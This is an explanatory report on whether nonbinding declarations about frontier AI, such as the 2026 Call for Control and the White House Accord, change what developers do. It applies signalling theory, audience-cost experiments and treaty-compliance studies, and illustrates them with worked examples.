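# Whether nonbinding declarations about frontier AI change what developers do

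## What a nonbinding declaration is and whom it addresses

A nonbinding declaration is a public statement of intent, issued by governments, companies or both, that creates no legal duty a court could enforce. Since 2023 governments and AI companies have issued many of them about frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day. A company that has publicly promised to test its models might test them more carefully as a result. It might also carry on as before, in which case the declaration's only effect would be to reassure voters and customers. How often each happens is an open question.

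In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, twenty-two leaders and ministers asked companies for transparent safety protocols, testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution. No company signed, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the launch list.

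Eight days later, six technology executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The executives came from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. They promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The signatories named no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor or evaluator and, within limits, how its models are tested.

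Both groups of signatories wanted outsiders to check AI models, which the politicians requested and the executives promised. A declaration's addressee is the party whose conduct the text names, and its audience is whoever the signatory wants to impress. In the first clause of the Call, the addressee is the AI industry. But the audience for Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was Singaporeans. He explained his signature the next day in a Facebook post about what AI could do for the Republic and its people, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In the Accord, the companies are their own addressees, and the audience is someone else. In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments should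 give people more confidence in the technology.

Nonbinding declarations usually address frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and, less obviously, Nvidia, which is better known for its chips. Many declarations ask these companies to publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The "transparent safety protocols" in the Call are similar. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safeguards.

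Some declarations deal instead with capability transfer, the passing of AI ability to another party through models, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), chips, know-how or the copying of outputs. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the sensitive technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It mostly addresses the governments that signed it. It would affect a developer only if one of those governments turned it into a rule about what the company may sell and to whom.

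### Binding and nonbinding agreements in law

The legal difference between binding and nonbinding agreements is simplest between states. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) gives the fullest recent account. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A state that signs one has a duty to observe its terms, is responsible for violations, and may face legal remedies such as reparations or countermeasures. A nonbinding agreement carries none of these consequences, so a state can leave it at any time without breaking the law.

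It can be hard to tell a binding agreement from a nonbinding one. Some lawyers look to what the parties intended, others to the text, subject and context, and governments sometimes disagree about a document they have all accepted. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as nonbinding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. The choice of verb can matter a lot. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that the State Department's review of a draft nonbinding agreement may be no more than an email suggesting "intend to" in place of "shall".

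The gap between treaties and nonbinding declarations is also narrower in practice than in law. International law has few means of enforcement, so states keep treaties largely for the same reasons they keep informal promises: self-interest, reputation and the hope that the other side will reciprocate. This is a reason to take nonbinding declarations seriously, but it applies only partly to companies. Governments can pass laws that bind developers, inspect them and fine them, so the difference between a voluntary promise and a statute is much greater for a developer than the difference between a communiqué and a treaty is for a state.

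Lawmakers can later codify a voluntary promise, which means writing it into law. The US Congress did this in the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which implemented the Kimberley Process, a nonbinding scheme to keep conflict diamonds out of world trade. The signatories of the White House Accord acknowledged that as the technology evolves "it may make sense to codify these steps".

### Why governments choose promises they cannot enforce

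Nonbinding agreements appeal to American presidents mainly because they are flexible. A president can make one on practically any topic without asking Congress, while a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. When members of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Obama administration had not submitted the Iran deal as a treaty, he answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Foreign partners often have the same problem. A US nuclear regulator explained that an agency in Colombia needs approval from the country's highest authority before it can sign anything binding, so the Americans settle for a nonbinding text. Nonbinding agreements are also easier to leave, and an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that she wanted this option because her agency's funding might disappear.

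Nonbinding agreements also appeal to governments because they can be kept secret. Until September 2023 the US executive had no general duty to report them to Congress or publish them, and the law that took effect then covers only some of them. In an example from AI policy, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, after an August 2026 White House meeting with the large developers, that the government was withholding its rules for frontier models from the public, which annoyed smaller labs. A declaration is public by definition, so secrecy cannot explain why anyone issues one, but speed, the absence of ratification and the ease of exit can.

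A nonbinding commitment is less credible than a binding one, so officials who badly want the other side to keep its promises tend to ask for a binding text. When George W. Bush proposed a nonbinding arms reduction agreement to Vladimir Putin, Putin held out for a legally binding one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed.

Nobody knew how common nonbinding agreements were, because no central register existed even inside the US government. Bradley and colleagues built two databases. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, the texts that leaders issue after a meeting. The other holds more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements, which look much like treaties and often have numbered articles and termination clauses. Agencies frequently leave these agreements unpublished. To find them, the researchers examined 82 agencies and offices, of which eleven had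 substantial collections online. They also filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued the three least responsive departments (State, Defense and Homeland Security). Research assistants then coded the texts, and the researchers interviewed officials about how they had come to write them.

The State Department advises agencies to keep words such as "will" and "agreement" out of nonbinding texts because they suggest a legal duty. Yet "will" appears in 84% of the joint statements and 69% of the formal agreements. Firm wording is therefore a poor guide to legal force. The Call for Control, for example, refers to "mandatory" testing but does not legally require anything.

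Some 57% of the formal agreements provide for cooperation between regulators and 53% for exchanging information. In many such arrangements, if one side defaults, the other can stop cooperating without losing a large investment. A binding agreement may be preferable where one side must pay first and wait for the other to perform, according to the paper. This gives some reason to expect more from AI declarations about sharing test results than from those about holding a model back, because a developer that delays a release while its rivals press on may lose customers it cannot recover.

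By 2016, the last year of the comparison, nonbinding agreements were beginning to outnumber binding ones in the data. But the Defense Department had handed over only several hundred of the roughly 6,000 documents it identified in response to the lawsuit. Older records are also harder to find, so better filing could explain part of the apparent growth. Nearly all the officials interviewed did report relying more on such agreements. A more serious limit for this report is that the study covers only agreements between states, or between states and international organisations, and leaves out company pledges. The coding also covers only what the texts contain, so it doesn't show how often the parties did what they had written.

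Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. He argued that states design treaties to make their promises believable by staking the nation's reputation on them. A government may prefer an informal agreement if it wants to avoid a visible pledge, avoid ratification, settle something quickly and quietly, or stay free to modify or renounce the deal. Informal agreements can still cover serious matters, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

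In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) replaced the division between binding and nonbinding agreements with three scales. Hard law combines precise wording, legal obligation and delegation to a third party that interprets and applies the rules. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these. They argue that soft law lets parties reach agreement more easily, adapt under uncertainty, give up less sovereignty and compromise across wide differences. On these scales, the White House Accord is fairly specific about who inside a company should oversee what, but it carries no legal obligation and delegates little, since each company works with an auditor that no common authority appoints. The leaders who signed the Call were vaguer about what developers should do but more ambitious about delegation, because they wanted governments to explore an international body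 that could set standards and enable verification.

Penalties are also sometimes unnecessary. The legal scholars Guzman and Meyer give the example of simple coordination, where everyone gains from doing the same thing and only needs to know what it is. If developers all want a common format for reporting incidents, a published text may be enough to produce one. Nonbinding declarations succeed most easily in such cases, but these successes are also the least impressive because the parties had no reason to cheat.

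### Who promises what to whom

Declarations about frontier AI come in three kinds, according to who speaks and who is supposed to act.

- **Governments speaking about developers.** The Call for Control belongs here, as does the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. The companies are addressees without being signatories, so none of them has given its word.
- **Developers promising governments.** The White House Accord is an example. Here a named company has accepted a named task, and an outsider can at least ask whether it has carried it out.
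- **Developers promising each other.** Pure cases are scarcer. The Accord contains a small one, in that the companies agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices together.

A single declaration can contain both governments' statements about developers and promises by the developers themselves. In November 2026, six governments, including those of Canada and France, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

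In response to a declaration, a developer could test its models for dangerous capabilities more thoroughly or let external evaluators do so. It could publish a safety framework and its test results, guard its model weights better against theft, and delay, restrict or cancel a release. It could also report incidents it would previously have kept private, refuse to sell to certain customers, or pause training. A declaration usually covers only some of these actions. The Accord's four layers concern testing and internal control, but not sales or pausing. The leaders behind the Call wanted testing, transparency and incident reports but, as The Straits Times observed, did not outright suggest a slowdown.

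### Two answers to the question

On one view, declarations do shape what developers do. They give companies a common standard to converge on and legislators a draft to start from. They also create routines, because a company that keeps its commitments under the Accord will have a team, an auditor and a board committee assigned to check whether its controls work, and people tend to do the work they are assigned. Outsiders can also use a declaration to press for compliance. Dissident groups in the Soviet Union and its satellites rallied around the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which were nonbinding, and many historians count this among the important causes of the Soviet collapse. An employee or a journalist might hold a developer to its published commitments in the same way, though the stakes would be much smaller.

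On the other view, the signatories are mostly addressing people at home. A prime minister with no frontier developer in the country can demand mandatory testing at little political risk, and voters worried by a summer of AI incidents will see a leader who acted. Companies can use a voluntary accord to make legislation look unnecessary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Developers were already running their own evaluations and publishing safety assessments before they signed, so much of what they promised may have required no change. Political scientists would call such a promise cheap talk, meaning a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender, whether it is true or false.

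One text can serve both purposes. Wong could be speaking to Singaporeans and still add a little to the pressure on companies in California. A promise an executive makes purely to calm customers may later constrain the company if those customers remember it and would punish a breach, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. Conversely, a government may sincerely want safer models and sign a declaration that no developer acts on. So a signatory's motives, even when known, do not establish whether the declaration had an effect. Judging that requires comparing what developers did afterwards with an estimate of what they would have done without it.

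## How signalling theory explains promises without legal force

A promise that no court can enforce can still change conduct in two ways. It can give other people information about the signatory, which affects how they treat the signatory. It can also give the signatory a stronger reason to do what it promised, if breaking a public promise would harm it more than never having made one. Economists and political scientists study both effects in signalling theory. Much of this theory was first developed to explain how governments threaten each other before wars, and parts of it apply poorly to AI companies.

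### When cheap talk is informative

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk, which carries no direct expense or penalty for the sender, can sometimes be believed. In the paper's model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. How much the receiver can learn depends on how closely their interests agree.

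Their model can be adapted to AI with made-up numbers. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new system is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger exactly. The developer wants them only 0.1 lighter, perhaps because an accident would ruin it too. If the regulator believed any number it heard, a developer whose system had a danger level of 0.6 would report 0.5, and the regulator would learn to distrust exact figures.

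A cruder message can still be credible. Suppose the developer reports only whether the danger is above or below 0.7, and the regulator responds with the midpoint of that range, 0.85 for "above" and 0.35 for "below". No developer then gains by lying. One with a model at 0.8 wants restrictions of 0.7 and gets 0.85 by telling the truth. Lying would get it 0.35, which is much further from what it wants. But if the developer wanted restrictions lighter than the regulator did by 0.25 or more, the regulator would learn nothing even from this cruder message.

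A vague statement can be honest where a precise one could not be. This is a charitable explanation for the loose language in many declarations, though vagueness also has less innocent uses. When the parties' interests coincide completely, as with a common format for incident reports, cheap talk works well.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical studies of direct communication into two classes. In cheap-talk models, the sender can lie freely. In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. An external evaluator moves a developer some way towards verifiable disclosure. If nobody else can test an AI model, the developer's claim that it is safe is cheap talk. Once an evaluator has tested it, the developer can publish the findings or suppress them, but it can't easily invent different ones. Its silence may then be informative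 too, because people will wonder why a company would hide a good result.

### What others can learn from a signature

A signature on a declaration is informative only if some companies would refuse to give it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a given developer is serious about testing its models, and that every serious developer signs. Of 100 such developers, 40 would be serious. If 90% of the 60 unserious ones also sign, there are 94 signatories, and a signature raises the regulator's belief that a developer is serious from 0.4 to only about 0.43 (40/94). If only 20% of the unserious developers sign, there are 52 signatories, and the belief rises to about 0.77 (40/52).

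In general, if *p* is the prior belief that a developer is serious and *q* is the share of unserious developers that sign, the belief after a signature is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

How much a regulator learns from a developer's signature depends on *q*, the probability that an unserious developer signs, even if the declaration's text stays the same. Unserious developers will sign less often if signing commits them to something they would find expensive. If every developer is happy to sign, the regulator learns almost nothing about any of them.

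On these assumptions, a refusal to sign is more informative than a signature, because only unserious developers refuse. In practice, a refusal is weaker evidence, because a serious company might also decline if its lawyers dislike the wording or it has already promised something stricter.

The regulator in the second case has learned a lot, but developers may not have changed anything. The signatories may behave better than the others only because the better-behaved companies signed, which is the selection effect. A declaration can change behavior directly only if it changes what the signatory stands to gain or lose.

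### Audience costs, tied hands and sunk costs

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) gives the best-known account of how a public statement can be credible without legal force. It models two governments in a dispute that might lead to war. Each knows how willing it is to fight and has a reason to exaggerate, so a private assurance from either is cheap talk. The crisis is a war of attrition, in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a domestic political penalty that grows as the public confrontation continues.

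The growing cost of backing down makes public escalation a signal of resolve. A leader who has no intention of fighting does better to give up early, so one who keeps escalating in public is more likely to mean it, and the opponent can update its beliefs accordingly. The growing cost can also trap a leader who was not originally willing to fight, who may go so far in public that backing down becomes worse than fighting. If both sides reach that point before either has learned enough about the other, they go to war. Fearon expected democracies to be better at sending such signals, because voters can remove a leader who backs down.

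Lock-in matters more for AI declarations, because it changes what the sender does as well as what others believe. Fearon distinguished between the loss from conceding an issue and the extra loss from conceding after taking a public stand. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a dangerous model may lose customers after an accident whether or not it promised anything. The audience cost of breaking its promise is only the extra loss it suffers because it had promised. If there is no extra loss, the declaration added nothing to the incentives the developer already had.

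Fearon's later article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They tie their hands by creating audience costs that they incur only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and bear the expense whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, though he acknowledges that real leaders sometimes do. Leaders in the model also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war, because those who keep their word incur no audience costs.

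A developer that spends heavily on a testing laboratory incurs a sunk cost, which suggests that it is serious, since a company with no interest in testing would rather keep the money. But the money is gone whether or not the developer runs the tests, so the spending adds no penalty for a later breach. The laboratory may still encourage testing by making each test cheaper. Signing a declaration requires very little spending at the time. If a signature makes a promise more believable, it must do so mainly by tying the signatory's hands, which means leaving it worse off if it breaks the promise.

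How tightly the hands are tied can be put as simple arithmetic. As a second illustration, suppose that keeping a promise costs a developer 10 in lost sales and that it would lose 40 if outsiders caught it breaking the promise. A developer concerned only with its own profits keeps the promise when

chance of detection × penalty ≥ cost of keeping the promise.

If a developer gains 10 by breaking its promise and loses 40 if caught, it is indifferent when the chance of detection is 0.25. With a chance of 0.2, the expected penalty is only 8, so the developer breaks its promise. A chance of 0.3 raises the expected penalty to 12, which is enough to make the developer keep it.

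Changing the numbers shows when a declaration is likely to fail. If a good excuse halves the penalty to 20, the chance of detection has to reach 0.5 to deter a breach. If a competitor's release raises the loss from waiting to 50, monitoring can't deter a breach, because even a developer certain to be caught loses only 40. If the promise is so vague that nobody can establish a breach, the chance of detection is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters. A developer will keep a promise in all these cases if doing so requires no sacrifice, but it would probably have done the same thing without the promise.

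### Evidence that audiences punish inconsistency

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test whether audiences impose such penalties. American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out. Others read that he had threatened to intervene, in some versions with a display or limited use of force, and had then backed down. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, as well as the American interests at stake, so that the result would not depend on one story.

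The empty threat reduced the president's support by 16 percentage points, according to *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015). The loss increased with the level of escalation. When Tomz asked respondents why they disapproved, 72% cited the president's inconsistency in "saying one thing and doing another".

Levy and colleagues extended the design to promises of restraint, which are closer to the promises AI developers make. A company that promises not to release a model above some level of danger breaks its word by releasing one. Between June and August 2014, the researchers recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to six versions of an invasion story. In two versions, the president justified his change of course by citing the agreement of military experts and new information about American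 interests.

| What the president first said | What he then did | Approval with no reason given | Approval when he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US would send forces | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send forces | Sent forces | 53% | Not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent forces | 41% | 51% |

Comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing isolates the penalty for inconsistency. The penalty was 22 points for abandoning a threat (29% against 51%) and 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out (41% against 53%). So respondents punished a broken promise of restraint, but only about half as much as an abandoned threat.

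The researchers suggest that respondents may have understood the promise to stay out as applying only "at this time", whereas the threat specified what would trigger action. They left this explanation for later work to test. If it is right, a developer that names the test result at which it will stop risks a larger penalty than one that promises to act responsibly.

Citing new information removed most of the penalty. The president who broke his promise to stay out but cited new information had 51% approval, statistically indistinguishable from the 53% for a president who had threatened force and used it. The one who dropped a threat for the same reason became more popular than a president who had promised to stay out from the beginning. A follow-up survey tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty on its own, the intelligence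 by slightly more.

Levendusky and Horowitz had introduced this treatment in an earlier experiment, in which 39% of participants approved of a president who backed down after citing new information and 33% approved of one who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis. Evers and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, likewise found that appealing to the national interest lowers the penalty for backing down.

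This is a serious problem for AI declarations because developers regularly get new information. A company that wants to release a model it had promised to hold back can cite a better safeguard, a reassuring internal test or a rival's launch, and customers usually can't check the first two. External evaluators might restore some of the penalty by contradicting false excuses. But some excuses are true, and a company that changed its plans for a good reason arguably shouldn't be penalized.

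### Why the penalty may be smaller outside surveys

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders rarely make a clear threat unless they are already committed to carrying it out. To keep some flexibility, they warn of unspecified "grave consequences" or, like the Eisenhower administration, promise to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Leaders who speak this vaguely can claim that almost any later action fulfils what they said.

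AI declarations also leave companies room to choose how they comply. Under the White House Accord, for example, a company could appoint a sympathetic evaluator, commission a narrow review and plausibly claim to have complied.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier statement. In the Suez crisis of 1956, their clearest case of an ultimatum backed by force, the leader backed down and the public at home did not punish him. They found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. When audience costs did appear, the public had usually wanted a tough policy before the leader made any threat, so it is hard to tell whether voters were punishing the bluff or the weak policy.

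The same ambiguity will arise with AI. If customers leave a developer that skipped a promised safety test, they may be reacting to the broken promise or to the untested product.

Defenders of the theory reply that rational leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so large penalties should seldom appear in the historical record. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), an author summary for the American Journal of Political Science, describes the extreme form of this problem, in which leaders would anticipate any audience costs large enough to observe and never back down. Some researchers therefore call these costs the "dark matter" of political science. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and that we can then see what happened to those leaders. I think they are right, but a shortage of punished breaches is still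 weak evidence that the penalty is small.

Survey experiments have weaknesses of their own. Snyder and Borghard point out that respondents who have just read that the president broke his word are bound to notice it, whereas ordinary news coverage may not make the breach so obvious. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on a political science blog, adds that the benchmark in almost all these experiments favours finding audience costs. It also reports that Americans disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, which is odd if the motive is concern for America's own reputation. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since it suggests that people may dislike inconsistency even when they have no stake in the promiser's reputation.

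All of these experiments concern presidents and wars. Survey respondents can disapprove of a president without giving anything up, while a business that drops an AI supplier has to find another one and rewrite its software. The 12-point penalty for a broken promise of restraint is therefore better evidence that people notice inconsistency than that a developer would lose money for breaking one.

### One statement, two audiences

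Public declarations usually reach several audiences at once, which affects how believable they are. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) compares what a sender can credibly tell each of two receivers in private with what it can credibly tell both in public.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some developers plan to move slowly and others quickly. Being thought slow is worth 5 to either kind with the regulator. Investors prefer speed, so a developer they think is slow loses 3 if it really is slow and 8 if it is quick, because a quick developer needs more capital. In private, every developer would tell the regulator that it is slow and investors that it is quick, so neither audience would learn anything. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the developer has to choose one claim. A slow developer gains 2 by saying it is slow (5 minus 3), while a quick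 one would lose 3 by saying the same (5 minus 8). Both audiences can therefore believe the public statement.

A second audience does not keep a developer honest if both audiences want to hear the same thing. A general promise of safety may please regulators, customers and investors alike, and if it does, a careless developer has no reason to avoid making it. Adding an audience can also make a developer less honest. A developer that wants help might tell a regulator in confidence that its model behaved dangerously, but deny the problem in public for fear of alarming customers. Developers may therefore report incidents more honestly through a confidential channel than in a public declaration.

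Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other while each also needs the agreement of people at home. The set of agreements those people would accept is the leader's win-set, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap. A leader may sign in good faith and still fail to deliver because he loses the argument at home, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

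Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, whose commitments had no legal force. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise towards the world level. Putnam argued that neither government would have done so without the summit, but that the summit succeeded only because a faction inside each government already wanted the policy and could use the foreign pressure to win the argument.

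A similar process could occur inside an AI company, where a chief executive who signs a declaration still needs the support of the board, investors and staff. A safety team that has spent months asking for more testing time might get it once the chief executive has promised testing in public. The declaration would then have had an effect without any outsider having to detect or punish a breach. This does require someone inside the company who already wants what was promised.

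### Four kinds of costly signal in AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this literature to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. They add two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's two, and both additions also appear in the political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

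| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples for AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the commitment | Public commitments to test and evaluate models; policy statements; votes in multilateral bodies |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Investment in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements for algorithms |
| Instalment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
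| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset them | Investment in more interpretable models; commitments to help develop standards |

In this scheme, signing the White House Accord ties a company's hands. Paying an outside auditor every year would be an instalment cost, and more informative than the signature because the company has to renew it. Research into interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand, is a reducible cost because it may eventually produce a better product. But that also weakens the signal, since a company might fund the research for purely commercial reasons.

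Licensing is a less convincing example of a signal when the developer is the sender. If the law requires every company to register its algorithms, serious and unserious companies both have to register, so observers can't use registration to tell them apart. They learn mainly about the government that imposes the requirement.

*Decoding Intentions* includes a case study on the release of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It discusses Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similarly capable product. The paper treats the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because the company gave up an early lead. No declaration had called for the delay, so it is evidence that developers can send costly signals, but not that declarations lead them to do so.

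CSET also warns that commercial actors may understand costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread a signal if they lack the context to assess it. A developer that publishes detailed test results to prove its good faith may reveal information it has security reasons to protect.

### Who could punish a developer

*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009) lists attitudes, expectations and institutions in its subtitle. All three matter for a company too. Somebody has to disapprove if the company breaks a promise and have the means to act on that disapproval, and executives have to expect this before they decide whether to keep it.

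Customers can stop paying a developer that breaks a promise, but most would never know that it had skipped a test. A large business customer such as a bank is better placed, because it could ask for the auditor's report before renewing a contract, or write the developer's promise into the contract itself, which would give the promise legal force.

Staff are the most likely to detect a breach because they know which tests the developer ran. They also have power because skilled researchers are hard to replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most employees threatened to leave unless he returned, which he did within days. But they were defending an executive rather than a safety commitment, and employees who own shares in a developer lose money if a release is late.

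Investors have great influence over a company but less reason to use it to enforce a promise. They share in the profits from an early release, so they may prefer that the company break a costly promise. They would object if the breach threatened to bring lawsuits or stricter regulation, so their reaction depends largely on what they expect regulators to do.

Regulators and legislators can impose the heaviest penalties. They can investigate, withdraw government contracts or replace a voluntary promise with a statute. Consumer-protection law may also let them act against a company that made false public claims. These powers deter a developer only if it expects officials to use them. A government that hosted the signing has some reason to overlook a breach, because exposing it would embarrass that government too.

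## What earlier voluntary pledges achieved, and how an effect is measured

Companies and governments made unenforceable promises long before they made any about AI, and researchers have followed a few of those earlier promises for a decade or more. Signatories often did roughly what they said they would, but this doesn't by itself show that the promises affected their behavior, because a signatory can keep a promise without changing anything it does.

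### Why good compliance can show nothing

By the early 1990s, a group of scholars had concluded that states generally comply with international agreements even with little enforcement. They blamed most violations on ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or events outside a government's control, and they preferred consultation and technical help to punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought these scholars drew the wrong conclusion from it.

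They describe a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a rival district that cut nothing. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

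Downs and colleagues propose measuring an agreement's depth of cooperation, which is how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the researcher has to estimate it, either from their conduct at the time of signing or by extending the earlier trend. Suppose a developer spends 10 days testing each new model, has been adding 5 days a year, and now promises 15 days from next year. The promise adds 5 days compared with its conduct at signing, but nothing compared with the trend. The developer will have a perfect record of compliance even if the promise changed nothing.

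Shallow promises also need little enforcement, so a record of keeping them is a poor guide to whether deeper ones would be kept. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two governments that each start with a 100% tariff. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend the deal for two periods. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of the deal, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. Even a threat to abandon the deal forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. By the same logic, a developer's record of publishing safety documents is weak evidence that it would keep a promise to hold back a profitable model.

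### The selection effect in numbers

Companies choose whether to sign a pledge and which pledges to sign. If the better-behaved companies are the ones that sign, this selection effect can look like an effect of the pledge. In an invented example, some developers sign a declaration on testing and others do not, and a researcher records how many of each group's new models go to an external evaluator before release.

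| | Before the declaration | After the declaration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Non-signatories | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

Someone who looks only at conduct after the declaration will see a gap of 50 points and may credit the promise with all of it. Someone who looks only at the signatories will credit it with 10. But testing also rose by 10 points among companies that had promised nothing, perhaps because it had become cheaper or a new law was on the way. Subtracting the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories gives

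(80 − 70) − (30 − 20) = 0.

On this estimate, the declaration had no effect. If the signatories had reached 95%, the estimated effect would have been 15 points. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the declaration, and this can fail in several ways. Signatories that already test 95% of their models have almost no room to improve. Non-signatories may start testing because the declaration led customers to expect it, so subtracting their change removes part of a real effect. Signatories may also improve their conduct to prepare for signing, so the "before" measurement already includes part of the effect.

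### Do agreements constrain or screen?

Political scientists have argued over these problems in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict the use of currency for ordinary international payments, such as paying for imports. Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting it made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and argued that governments kept the promise because breaking it would damage their reputation with markets.

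Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But the Fund usually urged a country to sign only after the country had reduced or removed its restrictions. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug.

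The timing supports von Stein's suspicion. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. After allowing for economic conditions, she could not distinguish how countries behaved in those four years from how countries behaved once they had signed. She then built a statistical model to remove the influence of factors that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, the treaty still made it 13 percentage points less likely to reimpose them. From the second year, the effect almost vanished.

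Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that don't intend to comply, because qualifying for it takes enough effort to deter them. Investors can therefore treat a signature as evidence that a country intends to comply, even though signing does little to constrain it.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that an agreement can both screen and constrain. A government may sign sincerely and later, in a crisis, want to break its word. If having signed makes it try harder to comply than a similar government that never signed, the treaty has constrained it. They also thought that countries liberalising to prepare for signing should count as evidence that the treaty had an effect. Von Stein had anticipated this objection and answered that countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards, which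 is odd if they were building a reputation for the years to come.

Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. They ran von Stein's model without correcting for selection and estimated a first-year effect of 14 points, compared with 10 when they replicated her corrected version. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the gap between her result and Simmons's. Most of the rest came from other modelling choices, especially how to account for the passage of time.

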